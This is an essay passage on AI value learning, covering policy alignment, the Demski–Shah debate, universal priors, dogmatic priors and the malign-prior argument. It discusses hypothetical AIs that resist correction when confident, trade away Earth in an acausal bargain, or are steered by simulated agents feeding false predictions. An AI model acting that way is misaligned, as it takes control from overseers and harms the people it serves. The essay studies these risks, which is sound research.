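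With assistance, players landed successfully more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33). Both differences were far too large to attribute to chance. Players' average agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

The study shows that the inferred physics was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the players believed it. There was no independent record of their beliefs, and a player with slow reactions might also act as if the game were slow. Reddy and colleagues allow that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which would probably help any player, whatever they believed. The human study tested only assistance, so the evidence that the method recovers rewards comes from the simulated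 people.

Later work also relies on known goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2025 study that inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The study could infer these beliefs because a server's goal is hardly in doubt (winning the game counts as 1 and losing it as 0), though it also had to restrict the form the beliefs could take. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour. *MMToM-QA* (2024) tests whether AI systems can understand people searching a home. The questions require inferring a person's belief given a goal, or the goal given a belief.

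### Telling the two men apart

For rain, an observer has several ways to find the missing half. Each gives different results for the two men with umbrellas.

| What the observer finds out | Believes 0.2, minds 6 | Believes 0.6, minds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most he will bear to stay dry on an ordinary day | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The same, in a borrowed coat that rain would damage by 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| The same, under a sprinkler with a known 0.5 chance of going off | 3.0 | 1.0 |
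| Most he will pay for a ticket worth 1 if it rains | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The chance of rain he states when asked | 20% | 60% |

The coat changes the stakes by a known amount, so the extra cost he will bear, divided by 3, is his probability. The sprinkler replaces his probability with a known one, so only his dislike of getting wet remains to be inferred. Watching him over time may also separate the two, if he learns. Once he accepts the forecast of 0.4, he will bear a cost of up to 2.4 if he is the first man, but only 0.8 if he is the second. Most methods cannot use this kind of evidence because they assume that a person's way of acting never changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops that assumption.

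Every row depends on an assumption about the man. He must believe the stated odds of the sprinkler, and he must report the probability he really acts on. He must also value something equally in all weathers, which is the issue Mr. Smith's bets raised. Suppose a third man gives rain a probability of 0.6, minds a soaking by 2, and finds an umbrella a burden of 1/3 in the rain and 2 in the dry. His expected burden is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2 = 1, and he will choose exactly as the first man does, whatever forecast he hears. An observer can safely ignore him, because hardly anyone minds carrying an umbrella six times as much on a dry day as on a wet one. Assumptions about psychology can also narrow the possibilities without any experiment. If most people in a town have seen the same forecast, his probability is unlikely to be far from it.

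The AI may not need the exact numbers either. Its advice changes only at *p* = 0.48, so it could ask him whether he thinks rain is more likely than not. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to predicting AI systems, examining which actions remain possible given an observer's uncertainty about an agent's model of the world.

### Worlds that no bet can settle

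Suppose a woman accepts an inconvenience of 1 to avoid killing the insects on her balcony, because they may be able to suffer, and that she would accept up to 1.2. Either she thinks the probability that insects suffer is 0.2 and gives their suffering a weight of 6, or she thinks it is 0.6 and gives their suffering a weight of 2. An AI that puts the probability at 0.4 would, as before, accept an inconvenience of up to 2.4 under the first explanation and 0.8 under the second, so it would protect the insects if it inferred the first and spray them if it inferred the second. Suppose also that no observation could show whether insects feel anything.

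A ticket that pays out if insects suffer is worthless, because nobody will ever know whether to pay. If the ticket instead pays on the verdict of a panel of scientists, its price shows only what she expects the panel to decide. The coat made her lose 3 more exactly when it rained, but nobody can arrange for her to lose 3 more exactly when insects suffer. The observer can double the number of insects, but this doubles both products, to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so they stay equal. A device with a known chance of hurting a creature that certainly suffers, such as a dog, would reveal only how much she minds hurting a dog. Waiting for her to learn whether insects suffer doesn't help either, because she has nothing to learn it from.

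She can still tell the AI how likely she thinks it is that insects suffer, or how much she would bear if she were certain they do. Either answer, if accurate, would separate her belief from her values. The AI could check what the man said about rain against the tickets he bought and the coats he protected, but it has nothing to check her answer against. If she cannot answer, or the AI has reason to doubt her, the decision to protect or spray depends on what its designers had it assume about the beliefs of people like her, and nothing she does on the balcony will correct that assumption.

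## An assistant that disagrees with the person it serves

The AI that advised the man with the umbrella kept his dislike of getting wet but replaced his probability of rain with its own. Value learning usually works this way. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Demski argues that an AI that does this can fail a person even if it knows her utility function exactly, though the practice seems harmless when the AI has better information than she does. He wrote the essay after making the claim to Stuart Armstrong, who challenged him to give examples.

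In his simplest example, the AI can carry out a plan now or never. Suppose success is worth 10 to the person, failure −20, and doing nothing 0. The AI and the person agree on all of this but not on how likely the plan is to succeed.

| | Probability of success | Expected value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| The person | 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14 |

An AI that maximizes the person's utility using its own probabilities will go ahead, although she would want to stop it. Demski proposes that the AI should use her probabilities as well as her utilities, in which case it does nothing. He admits that this situation might rarely arise, because people like to be involved in big decisions about their future, and a value-learning AI that knew this would have reason to set up safeguards in advance.

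### The two rules

Let A be the AI's probability function, H the person's probability function, and U her utility function. Let *e* stand for everything the AI has observed and worked out, and let R(*e*) = *a* be the proposition that the AI takes action *a* when it is in state *e*. A value-learning AI picks the action that maximizes

Σ A(*s* | R(*e*) = *a*) U(*s*),

where *s* ranges over possible worlds. Under policy alignment, the AI picks the action that maximizes

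Σ H(*s* | R(*e*) = *a*) U(*s*).

The rules differ only in whose probabilities they use. Both are updateless, since neither first drops the worlds in which *e* never happens. Demski gave the value learner this form so that nobody could blame its mistakes on updating. He sees policy alignment as closely analogous to UDT, in which an agent avoids conflict with its later selves by scoring every act with its initial prior. A policy-aligned AI likewise avoids conflict with the person by scoring every act with her prior.

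The AI cannot read H and U directly, so it uses its own beliefs to estimate them. In the plan example, it can remain 90% confident that the plan would succeed, but it holds back because it knows that the person expects a disaster. Demski thinks this makes large disagreements less dangerous, because the AI now goes wrong only if it misjudges what the person believes and wants.

Policy alignment also doesn't need to separate belief from value. In Jeffrey's theory, the sum in its rule is the value of the event that the AI takes action *a* in state *e*. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation changes the values of events but never their order, so the same action ranks highest in every description of the person. The value-learning rule lacks this property because it combines the utilities from one description with probabilities from another source.

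Suppose, for example, that the traveller at the fork lets a robot choose the path, and the robot gives Left World a probability of 0.3, where he gives it 0.5. The robot may have learned either his original utilities or the rotated ones, which describe the same preferences.

| Description the robot has learned | Scores under policy alignment | Scores under value learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Left 0.25, right −0.25 | Left −0.05, right 0.05 |
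| Rotated | Left 0.22, right −0.29 | Left −0.27, right −0.32 |

The policy-aligned robot goes left in both cases. The value-learning robot goes right if it has learned the original description and left if it has learned the rotated one, although no choice the traveller would ever make could reveal which description is correct.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the AI needs the person's whole ranking of events, including events she has never had to choose between. The two men with umbrellas behave identically on ordinary mornings. But if both trust the AI's forecast of 0.4, the man whose dislike of a soaking is 6 wants it to recommend the umbrella, and the man whose dislike is 2 does not. Their rankings differ, so the AI still has to find out which man it is serving.

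Policy alignment does more for the woman with the insects on her balcony. Under both explanations of her behaviour, she values sparing them at 1.2 and loses 1 by doing so. A policy-aligned AI therefore spares them, unless she would defer to the AI's own opinion about insects, while a value-learning AI has to guess which explanation is right.

### Knowing too much, or too little

Demski's other two examples depend on updateless reasoning. One is a version of Nesov's counterfactual mugging in which a digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and Omega predicts that the agent would have paid if it were odd. The person knows at most a hundred digits of pi, but the AI started with a database of the first million, which Demski treats as part of its prior.

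Suppose the digit is odd. The person's prior treats odd and even as equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as in the original case. The AI's prior gives even no weight, so paying is worth −$100 and the AI refuses. If Omega approaches the person instead, the AI may try to stop her from paying.

Demski also considers the opposite extreme, in case the problem is that the designers put too much knowledge into the prior. A universal prior contains no information about our world in particular and gives more weight to worlds that shorter computer programs can produce. It might give some strange world more weight than ours. That world's inhabitants could then offer to pursue human values there if the AI pursues their values on Earth.

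Suppose Earth has weight *w*, the strange world has weight 3*w*, and satisfying human values in either world is worth 10. Accepting the bargain scores 3*w* × 10 = 30*w* and refusing it scores *w* × 10 = 10*w*, so the AI hands over the Earth. Because the AI is updateless, evidence that it lives on Earth doesn't change its choice. A policy-aligned AI would accept only if people approved of the bargain. Demski doesn't think this particular scenario is very probable, but he finds it plausible that a universal prior would rank some odd worlds above ours and that a similar bargain might follow.

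### The box and the lottery ticket

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, one of the essay's first critics, wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #13* (2018) that he disagreed with it but had probably misunderstood it. He offered what he called a strawman of its argument, that AI systems should imitate people instead of working out what people want. The two approaches give different results when the AI and the person know different things, and he thought imitation was the wrong choice.

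In the discussion under *Policy Alignment*, Shah first discussed the digits of pi. He thought that if the AI knows the person will lose money to Omega, it should surely step in. Demski replied that his example would not persuade anyone who rejects paying in the original case, and offered another.

In the new example, Omega puts either $10 or $1,000 in a box, and the AI can press a button to take all of the money or half of it. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts that the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. There is a short proof of what Omega does, and the AI's initial database includes it. A value-learning AI already knows how much money is in the box, so taking less can only look worse. It takes everything and gets $10. The person doesn't know the amount. If she trusts Omega's predictions, she expects $500 from an AI that takes half and $10 from one that takes all, and a policy-aligned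 AI takes half. (Demski's reply has this AI taking all the money, which looks like a slip, and one reader queried it.)

One commenter objected that what Omega does depends on what the AI will do, so an AI that can prove what Omega does has already settled its own choice. If the proof isn't in its prior, a value-learning AI with a good decision theory can get the $500 too. Demski answered that the AI might know Omega's prediction without recognizing what the prediction implies about its own choice, for instance if Omega reasons from different axioms. The AI then cannot assign probabilities that connect the prediction to the choice.

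He agreed that removing the proof would help, but the designers would have to remove just enough. If the prior contains too much knowledge, the AI considers the outcome fixed whatever it does, and if it contains too little, the AI cannot work out what its policies would lead to. Demski calls this the problem of constructing a thin prior, and because of it he suspects that the right prior for an updateless AI is the human one. But a person's prior may also contain the wrong amount of knowledge. If she had the proof in her own prior, an AI that used her prior would also take everything and get $10.

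Shah's lottery example is more ordinary. Suppose the AI has worked out the winning numbers through a very complex simulation that it can't explain. Shah thought it should buy the ticket, even though a person who didn't know what the AI knew would object.

Demski said the answer depends on whether the person considers the AI calibrated about lottery tickets, meaning that events it gives a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. If she does, she will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is confident, even if she would never have picked these numbers, so the AI buys it. If she thinks its beliefs about lotteries are unreliable, she has no reason to want it to act on them.

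A person can be very sceptical of the AI and still want it to buy the ticket. Suppose the ticket costs $1 and the prize is $1,000,000. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the AI has the winning numbers, letting it buy is worth about $999 to her. The plan is much harder to approve because she loses 20 if it fails. It breaks even at a success probability of 2/3, which is odds of 2 to 1, while her probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4. If 0.2 was her probability before she heard the AI's opinion, she should approve the plan only if she thinks the AI is more than eight times as likely to be this confident about a plan that will succeed as about one that will fail. Demski's example therefore works only if 0.2 is her probability after allowing for the AI's confidence, which means she has already considered its record and judged it inadequate.

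### What the two sides mean by aligned

Shah restated Demski's thesis as the claim that optimizing even a known utility function is hard, and he thought the value-learning AIs in the examples were optimizing badly. Demski partly agreed. He argued that because no agent can see all the consequences of its actions, it has to maximize expected utility instead of utility itself, which requires a prior. Expected utility is then a proxy for what the person wants, and how good a proxy it is depends on the prior.

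They differed over an AI with a perfect prior, one that somehow matched the actual universe exactly. Demski said that people would have no reason to trust it. People might reasonably conclude that it was overconfident and want to shut it down. He calls an AI aligned when people have a good argument for believing that it has their interests in mind, so this AI would count as aligned only if it could justify its prior in terms they understood.

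Shah replied that if such an AI also had the true utility function, he would be happy to say the job was done, even if it couldn't explain itself. He thought both his and Demski's notions of alignment were reasonable, but granted that his own did not seem achievable in practice. He also said he generally favoured approaches like policy alignment and was more confused about the theory behind it. By the end, they disagreed more about whether an AI that happens to be right but cannot show it has failed the person than about what to build.

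If the AI is right, holding back from the plan means an expected loss of 7, and if the person is right, going ahead means an expected loss of 14. Each rule looks best by the probabilities it uses, so these figures alone are not a reason to prefer policy alignment. The argument for policy alignment is stronger when the person has to decide whether to switch the AI on, because she can judge only by her own probabilities, and by those a value-learning AI will sometimes do her serious harm with complete confidence.

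This bears on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Demski points out that a value-learning AI can always resist people if it is sure enough that they are opposing a good plan irrationally. A policy-aligned AI can be just as sure about the plan and still conclude that people would want it to defer on principle. He doesn't claim that it must conclude this, and suggests that designers might bias it to require a lot of evidence before deciding that people don't want it to defer in some case.

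### Doing better than the person

Shah also asked how such an AI could outperform the person. The usual answer is that it has better estimates of what will happen, but this AI has to use the person's estimates. It could explain its plan until she approved, but then its target would be something it could manipulate. A reader who posts as jbash objected more bluntly that if he wanted an AI that did what he already thought best, he could just give it orders, and that the point of a smarter one is that it can achieve things he couldn't think up.

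Demski gave several answers. The AI may have more computing power to search for plans that score well by the person's own probabilities and utilities. It may contain a planning program she trusts, so she can describe a management problem at work and the AI will tell her the solution. She may also trust some algorithm's beliefs more than her own, or would if certain conditions held that the AI can check. She would then prefer the AI to use those beliefs, so it does.

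The rule discourages manipulation because it scores actions by what she believes and wants now, not by what the AI could talk her into. Persuading her doesn't improve the AI's score unless she would already approve of being persuaded in that way.

Another commenter raised a difficulty with the planning example. The person wants the right answer, but the AI produces a particular string of words, and beforehand she thinks any particular string is unlikely to be the answer. The commenter asked whether a policy-aligned AI would therefore stay silent. Demski said he would try to write up a proof that the AI could do what he claimed.

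One reply is that the rule scores each action together with the state in which the AI takes it. The person only has to think that 42 is probably right if the AI is in a state where a calculation she trusts has produced it, even if she didn't expect that answer in advance. But this requires her to have a sensible opinion about the AI's state, which may include a huge stream of data that no human could understand. Demski suggests that the AI should choose between short descriptions of its whole policy, such as "report whatever the planning program finds", because a person can judge those. He doesn't consider this entirely satisfactory. A computer program is also a short description of a policy, and people may not understand what it will do.

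He also concedes that people can easily be wrong about which programs to trust, and he thinks an AI could do only a little better. He answers the worry that human beliefs are bad by arguing that people can learn almost anything eventually, so an AI using a human prior will mostly act as if it had learned a great deal. But human beliefs are probably also inconsistent, so the AI still has to decide which of them are real and which are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann found that behaviour alone cannot settle this question for human goals, and policy alignment raises it for human beliefs too.

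One reader preferred a compromise in which the AI acts on its own beliefs but asks for clarification whenever its choice differs too much from what policy alignment recommends. This seems sensible for most decisions. The AI would buy the lottery ticket if the person was merely indifferent, but it would stop and ask about the plan, where one rule gives 7 and the other −14. The compromise doesn't help when there is no time to ask, as in Demski's example. Demski agreed with this reader that people would easily find cases where policy alignment fails, though he expected such cases to be harder to find than failures of value learning.

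Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", thought the essay had left out the main consideration, which is whether probabilities are objective facts that an AI could discover or measures of how much a person cares. Demski told Dai that he accepted the proposal only as far as he accepted UDT, "which is not entirely".

### The prior that people would endorse

Demski returned to the argument in November 2020, in a comment on an essay about what its author, fellow alignment researcher John Wentworth, calls the pointers problem. People care about things that exist in their own picture of the world, and an AI with a better picture may find nothing in it that corresponds to those things. For example, a family might try to keep its ancestors' ghosts happy, and an AI whose model of the world contains no ghosts has to work out what helping that family would mean.

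Demski replied that an AI serving a perfectly rational person should use her beliefs, because that maximizes expected utility from her point of view. An AI with a perfect copy of her utility function could still make plans she had good reason to fear if it believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and she did not trust that belief. If she did trust the AI's model, an AI that started from her prior would trust it too, so using her prior would lose nothing. He concluded that learning a person's prior is as much a part of alignment as learning her values.

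The claim that nothing is lost is true by the person's own reckoning, but it would be equally true of someone with absurd beliefs, who also expects to do best if everyone acts on them. If the person in the plan example has misjudged the AI, she loses an expected 7 by the AI's probabilities, and she would never find that loss by calculating with her own prior.

Demski had considered this objection in 2018 and acknowledged that actual human beliefs are often irrational and inadequate for the task. He now proposed that the AI should use the prior people would endorse on reflection, rather than one it could extract from their behaviour or brains. Suppose the person's 0.2 came from reading about a single vivid failure, and she would raise it to 0.7 after thinking about how unrepresentative the story was. The plan is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, and the AI should go ahead.

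This version is closer to what most people want from an adviser, but it is harder for the AI, which has to predict what the person would conclude after more thought and needs a standard for what counts as thinking well. Demski suggests that people already have such standards and that the AI can learn them. People have often discovered that something they valued does not exist, and the AI should learn how they believe one ought to respond, which may differ from how they actually respond.

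In a follow-up essay in January 2021, he made the ghosts central to the family's morality, including its reasons for being honest and not murdering relatives. The family members would react somehow if they learned that there were no ghosts, and an AI might predict that reaction perfectly. But they might not trust the reaction, and would want to think carefully before anyone treated it as their real opinion. An AI that updated the way they actually do could therefore act on a response they reject.

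The same essay explains how a person can keep her own standards and still defer to a better-informed AI. For example, she has some idea of what depression is, but she may believe that an outstanding psychiatrist is better than she is at judging who is depressed. She trusts the psychiatrist because her own beliefs imply that the psychiatrist's judgments are closer to the truth. Demski wants an AI to use models that she would trust for the same reason, rather than aim for estimates that agree with hers, which it could achieve by deceiving her.

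Wentworth agreed that an ideal solution would need this kind of philosophical work. He mainly disagreed with Demski's doubt that any general method could match the concepts in one model of the world with those in another. Wentworth thinks such a method probably exists, as long as it can report failure when there is no match, as with ghosts. His optimism depends on the hypothesis that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. If that is right, he expects that matching concepts, along with some other tools, would probably be enough to bring an AI close to human values and let it correct the remaining errors. He would still want the philosophical work before feeling confident.

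*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) tries to avoid relying on Wentworth's hypothesis. It proposes that, by default, people care only about things they could in principle easily understand or influence. An AI could therefore look for human concepts by ordering the variables in its model from the easiest for people to grasp to the hardest. For instance, people are more likely to care about a diamond than about the individual atoms inside it, even if no other kind of mind has a concept of diamonds. Q Home mentions policy alignment in only one line, as arguably an earlier example of putting the human perspective ahead of external things.

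Both proposals concern what people's concepts refer to, not how much weight people give to each possibility. The person and the AI in the plan example already mean the same thing by success. A perfect translation between their models would still leave her at 0.2 and the AI at 0.9, and the designers would have to choose which number the AI acts on.

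## Giving the AI a ready-made mathematical prior

Designers who don't want to choose between a person's prior and an AI's could look for one defined by mathematics alone. The best-known candidate is the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It favours worlds that short programs can generate. If a single mathematical prior were correct for every reasoner, designers could install it, and people's values would enter only through the utility function.

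### Weight by program length

A program here is a string of 0s and 1s, and each extra bit halves its weight, so a program of *n* bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A world's weight is the total weight of all the programs that produce it. *Probabilities are not the right concept* uses the sunrise as an example. Before 1 June 2026, all the evidence fitted both a law that the sun rises every day and a law that it rises every day until that date and never again. The program for the second law needs extra bits to state the exception. If it needs 20, the second law starts with about a millionth of the weight of the first.

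A program's length in bits depends on the universal machine (a general-purpose computer) that runs it. There are infinitely many such machines, each with its own language. Matolcsi points out that in some language "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program, because Bigfoot is built into it.

The standard reply is that any universal machine can imitate any other if its input starts with a translator program. Suppose the translator takes 100 bits. Switching machines then lengthens each world's program by at most 100 bits, so it lowers each world's weight by at most a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. If one world's weight falls by that factor and another's stays the same, the ratio between them changes by the same factor.

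Evidence can undo even a change of this size. Suppose a light is always green in World A, while in World B it is green or red with equal probability. Each green reading is twice as likely in A, so it provides one bit of evidence and doubles A's weight relative to B's. A hundred green readings cancel a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ in B's favor. But evidence can't change the relative weights of two worlds that predict the same observations, as with the woman's question about whether the insects on her balcony suffer.

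| Worlds compared, in a language that puts the first 100 bits behind | At the start | After 100 green readings | After 200 green readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light always green : light green half the time | 1 : 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 : 1 | 2¹⁰⁰ : 1 |
| Insects suffer : insects do not suffer | 1 : 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 : 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 : 2¹⁰⁰ |

For pure prediction, the permanent part of the prior is harmless, because worlds that look the same to every observer lead to the same predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a theorem that limits the number of mistakes the universal prior makes in predicting any sequence that a program can produce. The limit is a multiple of the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, so changing the machine adds only a fixed number to that limit. The woman's AI, however, has to decide whether to spray. It could predict everything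 it will ever see equally well in either this language or one with the opposite bias, but in this language it would give her insects practically no weight, and in the other it would treat their suffering as almost certain.

The universal prior also gives no weight to worlds that no program can produce. Matolcsi mentions an old thought experiment by Dai, in which trustworthy aliens say they have a device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop running, which no computer can do. An agent with this prior must treat their claim as certainly false, and no evidence can change its mind because updating can never raise a weight of zero.

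### An agent that never tests its prior

Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts from a universal prior over all environments that a program can produce and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can determine everything AIXI does, although the theorem about prediction had suggested that the choice might not matter much for such an agent either.

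They first built a machine that makes AIXI indifferent to its own actions. If the agent acts for *m* steps, each program for this machine starts with *m* bits that scramble the agent's actions before the rest of the program reads them. Every pattern of scrambling has the same weight, so every action leads to the same mixture of results and AIXI has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow almost any policy the designers like. Take an agent whose rewards range from 0 to 1. Doing nothing will bring it an average of 0.02, and opening a door would bring it 1 forever. The designers add a world that looks exactly like the agent's ordinary expectations for as long as it does nothing, but gives it a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. They give this world, which Leike and Hutter call hell, 100 times the weight of everything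 else together. Doing nothing is still worth 0.02, since both possibilities pay the same for it. Opening the door is worth at most

(100/101) × 0 + (1/101) × 1 ≈ 0.0099,

so the agent leaves it shut.

The agent will never learn otherwise, because hell predicts everything the agent sees while doing nothing, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1. That ratio amounts to less than 7 bits, and opening the door once would settle the matter, but the agent judges that the experiment is not worth the risk. So even when worlds differ in what an agent could observe, evidence may fail to correct its prior, because the agent must also be willing to look.

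This applies to Bayesian agents more generally, although Leike and Hutter note exceptions. If the agent cares only about the next reward, no threat of a bad future can deter it. If the agent can undo every mistake and looks far enough ahead, it eventually does as well as possible. Designers can also add a drive to explore, but the agent has to try things it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

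Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and their proofs don't show that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic agent. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some reference machine. This may not exclude the machine used for the agent at the door. The translator in one direction needs only about 7 bits, and the length of the other depends mostly on the length of the policy's description, which is short for "do nothing". Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the more basic objection that someone still has to choose the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by weighting machines according to how easily they imitate each other, but the calculation has no stable solution.

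The definition of a universal prior allows both machines, so a designer who rejects the dogmatic one because hell is obviously improbable is relying on their own judgment, which may be right.

### Predictions with other agents behind them

Even a natural machine might produce a prior that people would not want an AI to act on. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that some short programs describe whole universes, and that intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then copy the data that person has seen into an easily described part of their own universe, and follow it with a false continuation that would make the person act as the beings wish. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops this argument and credits it to Christiano.

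Suppose the correct program for an AI's observations takes 900 bits, some to specify the laws of physics and the rest to locate the AI's camera in the universe. Another program, for a simpler universe whose inhabitants imitate the camera's output, takes 890 bits. Both fit everything the AI has seen, so the second has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the first. If the inhabitants output false data just before an irreversible decision, the AI will be about 99.9% confident in the false prediction, and the result that refutes the second program will come only after the decision is made.

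These lengths are invented, and nobody knows which program would be shorter. The imitators' program may save bits because it doesn't have to specify which camera to copy. Its inhabitants can look for the decisions most worth influencing and copy the data used to make them.

Matolcsi makes a version of this argument about simulations. Our time looks like one in which a species either spreads to other planets or dies out, and such periods use a tiny share of a universe's energy. He argues that if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilization uses a billionth of its resources to simulate minds in such a period, the simulated minds vastly outnumber the real ones. Anyone about to make a very important decision should then suspect that they are in a simulation, perhaps one designed to influence how their counterparts outside it decide.

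The main doubt is whether the imitators would have enough computing power. The AI would have to calculate the prior, which means running the imitators' universe along with every other program. The imitators have only the resources of their own universe, yet they must understand the AI's calculation well enough to steer it. The discussion under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* is about whether influencing the prior can take so much less computing power than using it. One reply is that such gaps are common, since there are nearly always faster and slower ways to solve the same problem. Someone can often predict the result of a calculation without being able to carry it out.

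It is also uncertain whether intelligent life is common among short programs. No real system can calculate the universal prior, and neural networks have different, implicit priors, so the argument doesn't apply to them directly. The argument is still a reason to doubt that a designer could install the formula and stop thinking about the prior. A designer who finds the imitators absurd has to add a rule to exclude them, and one who thinks they might exist has to decide how much their wishes should affect what the AI does.

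### Caring more about simple worlds

Scott Garrabrant, who said he cares nine times as much about the futures in which his biased coin lands heads, defends simplicity differently. He thinks simple universes matter more. He doesn't think they are likelier, because he believes that every mathematically possible universe exists and that none exists more than any other.

He presents the view as an imaginary conversation about creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. One speaker hopes the creatures will survive a coming disaster, and keeps hoping after he hears that the computer simulating them has stopped, because the rules still determine what would happen. When he learns that the rules take millions of bits to describe, he still wishes the creatures well, but much less strongly. He finds a rich world more beautiful when it arises from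 simple beginnings.

An agent with these preferences multiplies each world's utility by a weight that depends on that world's simplicity, so it acts just as if it believed in the universal prior. It carries an umbrella when simple continuations of its experience include rain. The other speaker objects that caring about simple worlds is different from expecting to see one. Garrabrant's spokesman replies that he prepares for simple events because his actions matter more to him in the worlds where they happen, and asks how that differs from expecting them.

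One worry is that this discriminates against people who live under complicated laws. To avoid the appearance of unfairness, Dai suggested treating every infinitely long string of bits as a program and caring about all of the strings equally. If a program is only 10 bits long, the bits after it have no effect, so one string in 1,024 runs it, compared with about one in a million for a 20-bit program. Caring equally about strings therefore means caring more about simple worlds. Garrabrant accepted this as the nearest he could get to treating all worlds equally. However, the machine determines which strings run which worlds, so a different machine would give a different version of equality.

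The best-known reply, *i like simplicity but not that much*, objects that Garrabrant's agent favours simple worlds too strongly. A world with simple laws and one miracle, such as a voice from the sky announcing a truth about the universe to everyone on Earth, seems fairly simple. But if the miracle takes 100 extra bits to describe, the agent cares about that world 2¹⁰⁰ times less than about the same world without it. Few people would say that one strange event makes their neighbours' lives that much less important.

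A commenter on the essay made a broader criticism. Suppose someone insists that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. In an infinite universe, some copies of him do live in solar systems with such a teapot, and he can say those are the copies he cares about. If Garrabrant can make his theory fit ordinary life by choosing suitable values, so can the believer in the teapot. Garrabrant agreed that there was no objective difference between the two cases. For him, simplicity really is important, in the way that killing really is bad, and it would still be important if he came to think otherwise.

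The reader also imagined two groups of physicists whose simplicity priors predict different results from a new particle collider. If the priors are only values, the experiment cannot prove either group wrong, because the group whose prediction fails can say it turned out to live in a world it cares less about. On the ordinary view, that group made a mistake. The ordinary view fits what physicists do after a failed prediction, although someone who holds Garrabrant's view would also change plans, since his actions can no longer affect the worlds with the other result.

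This resembles Dai's caring interpretation, but Dai was wary of making simplicity the standard. He thinks the original case for the universal prior was that it is never too far from the right prior, whatever that is. If a 100-bit program can calculate the right prior, the universal prior gives every world at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its proper weight, and enough evidence will close the gap in its predictions. Similarly, human brains hold finite information, so nobody's pattern of concern can be infinitely far from a universal prior. An agent that uses one may therefore look fairly reasonable to us while, in Dai's phrase, "using the wrong values". In the example of the woman's insects, a factor of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ would never show up in the AI's forecasts but would determine what the AI did on her balcony.

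### Obelisks and the burning bush

Matolcsi, who sympathizes with Garrabrant's denial that some worlds exist more than others, tried in 2026 to work out what follows if an agent cares more about simpler universes. He argues that the agent must also divide its concern among the places and times within each universe. Weighting only whole universes could leave the total value at stake infinite, because a universe whose program takes *n* bits may contain far more than 2ⁿ inhabited planets. The consistent approach, he argues, is to give more weight to places and times that take fewer bits to specify.

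People can change how easy they are to point to. Picking out one planet among 10²² takes about 73 bits. Suppose that "the planet with the biggest golden obelisk" takes only 40. A party held beside the obelisk then counts for 2³³ times as much as the same party on an ordinary planet, or about 8.6 billion times. Every civilization that cares in this way has a reason to build the biggest obelisk, and they would pour their resources into a race that mostly moves importance from one to another. Agreements between civilizations might limit the race, but Matolcsi expects some to defect. (He says the obelisk is a joke, and that the real race would probably be to run some enormous calculation that is easy to describe.)

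In a related example, a civilization writes a program for a perfect world that includes copies of its own members' minds. The program is too long to have much weight under the prior, and the civilization lacks the resources to run it. Instead, it covers whole galaxies with printed copies of the program's text. The program can now be described briefly as "the most common text in the universe," so the perfect world has a great deal of weight. Matolcsi calls this very silly. He credits both examples to a comment by researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Vivek Hebbar.

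Garrabrant's conversation covers the weights of whole worlds but not of places within them, so he could look for another way to keep the total finite. He could also add an exception for deliberate self-advertisement. Matolcsi thinks adding this exception is the right response, and that someone who regards the weights as values is free to do so. But a prior with exceptions for whatever people find silly is no longer a ready-made formula. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi adds that he expects similar tricks to work against every formally defined set of weights.

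He also argues there that choosing a simplicity prior is "cheating". Suppose a voice from a burning bush tells you this is the most just and merciful of all worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and convincingly explains why it contains evil. It would be strange to walk away because you had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds. In his view, nobody picked that prior before having any experience. It appeals to people who have seen physics succeed, so they have already updated on evidence and are presenting the result as their starting point. He would begin with a much broader set of concerns, in which simplicity has a very small share, and let the observed regularity of the world give it more weight.

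A prior isn't bad just because people learned it from experience, since they often learn what they value that way. The objection matters more to a designer who wants a neutral starting point, because a preference people acquired by living in an orderly world can't also be what they would choose with no information about any world. One of Garrabrant's readers similarly argued that evolution adapted minds to one environment over generations, so there is no reason to expect it to have left them with an unmodified simplicity prior.

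### Adding up without weights

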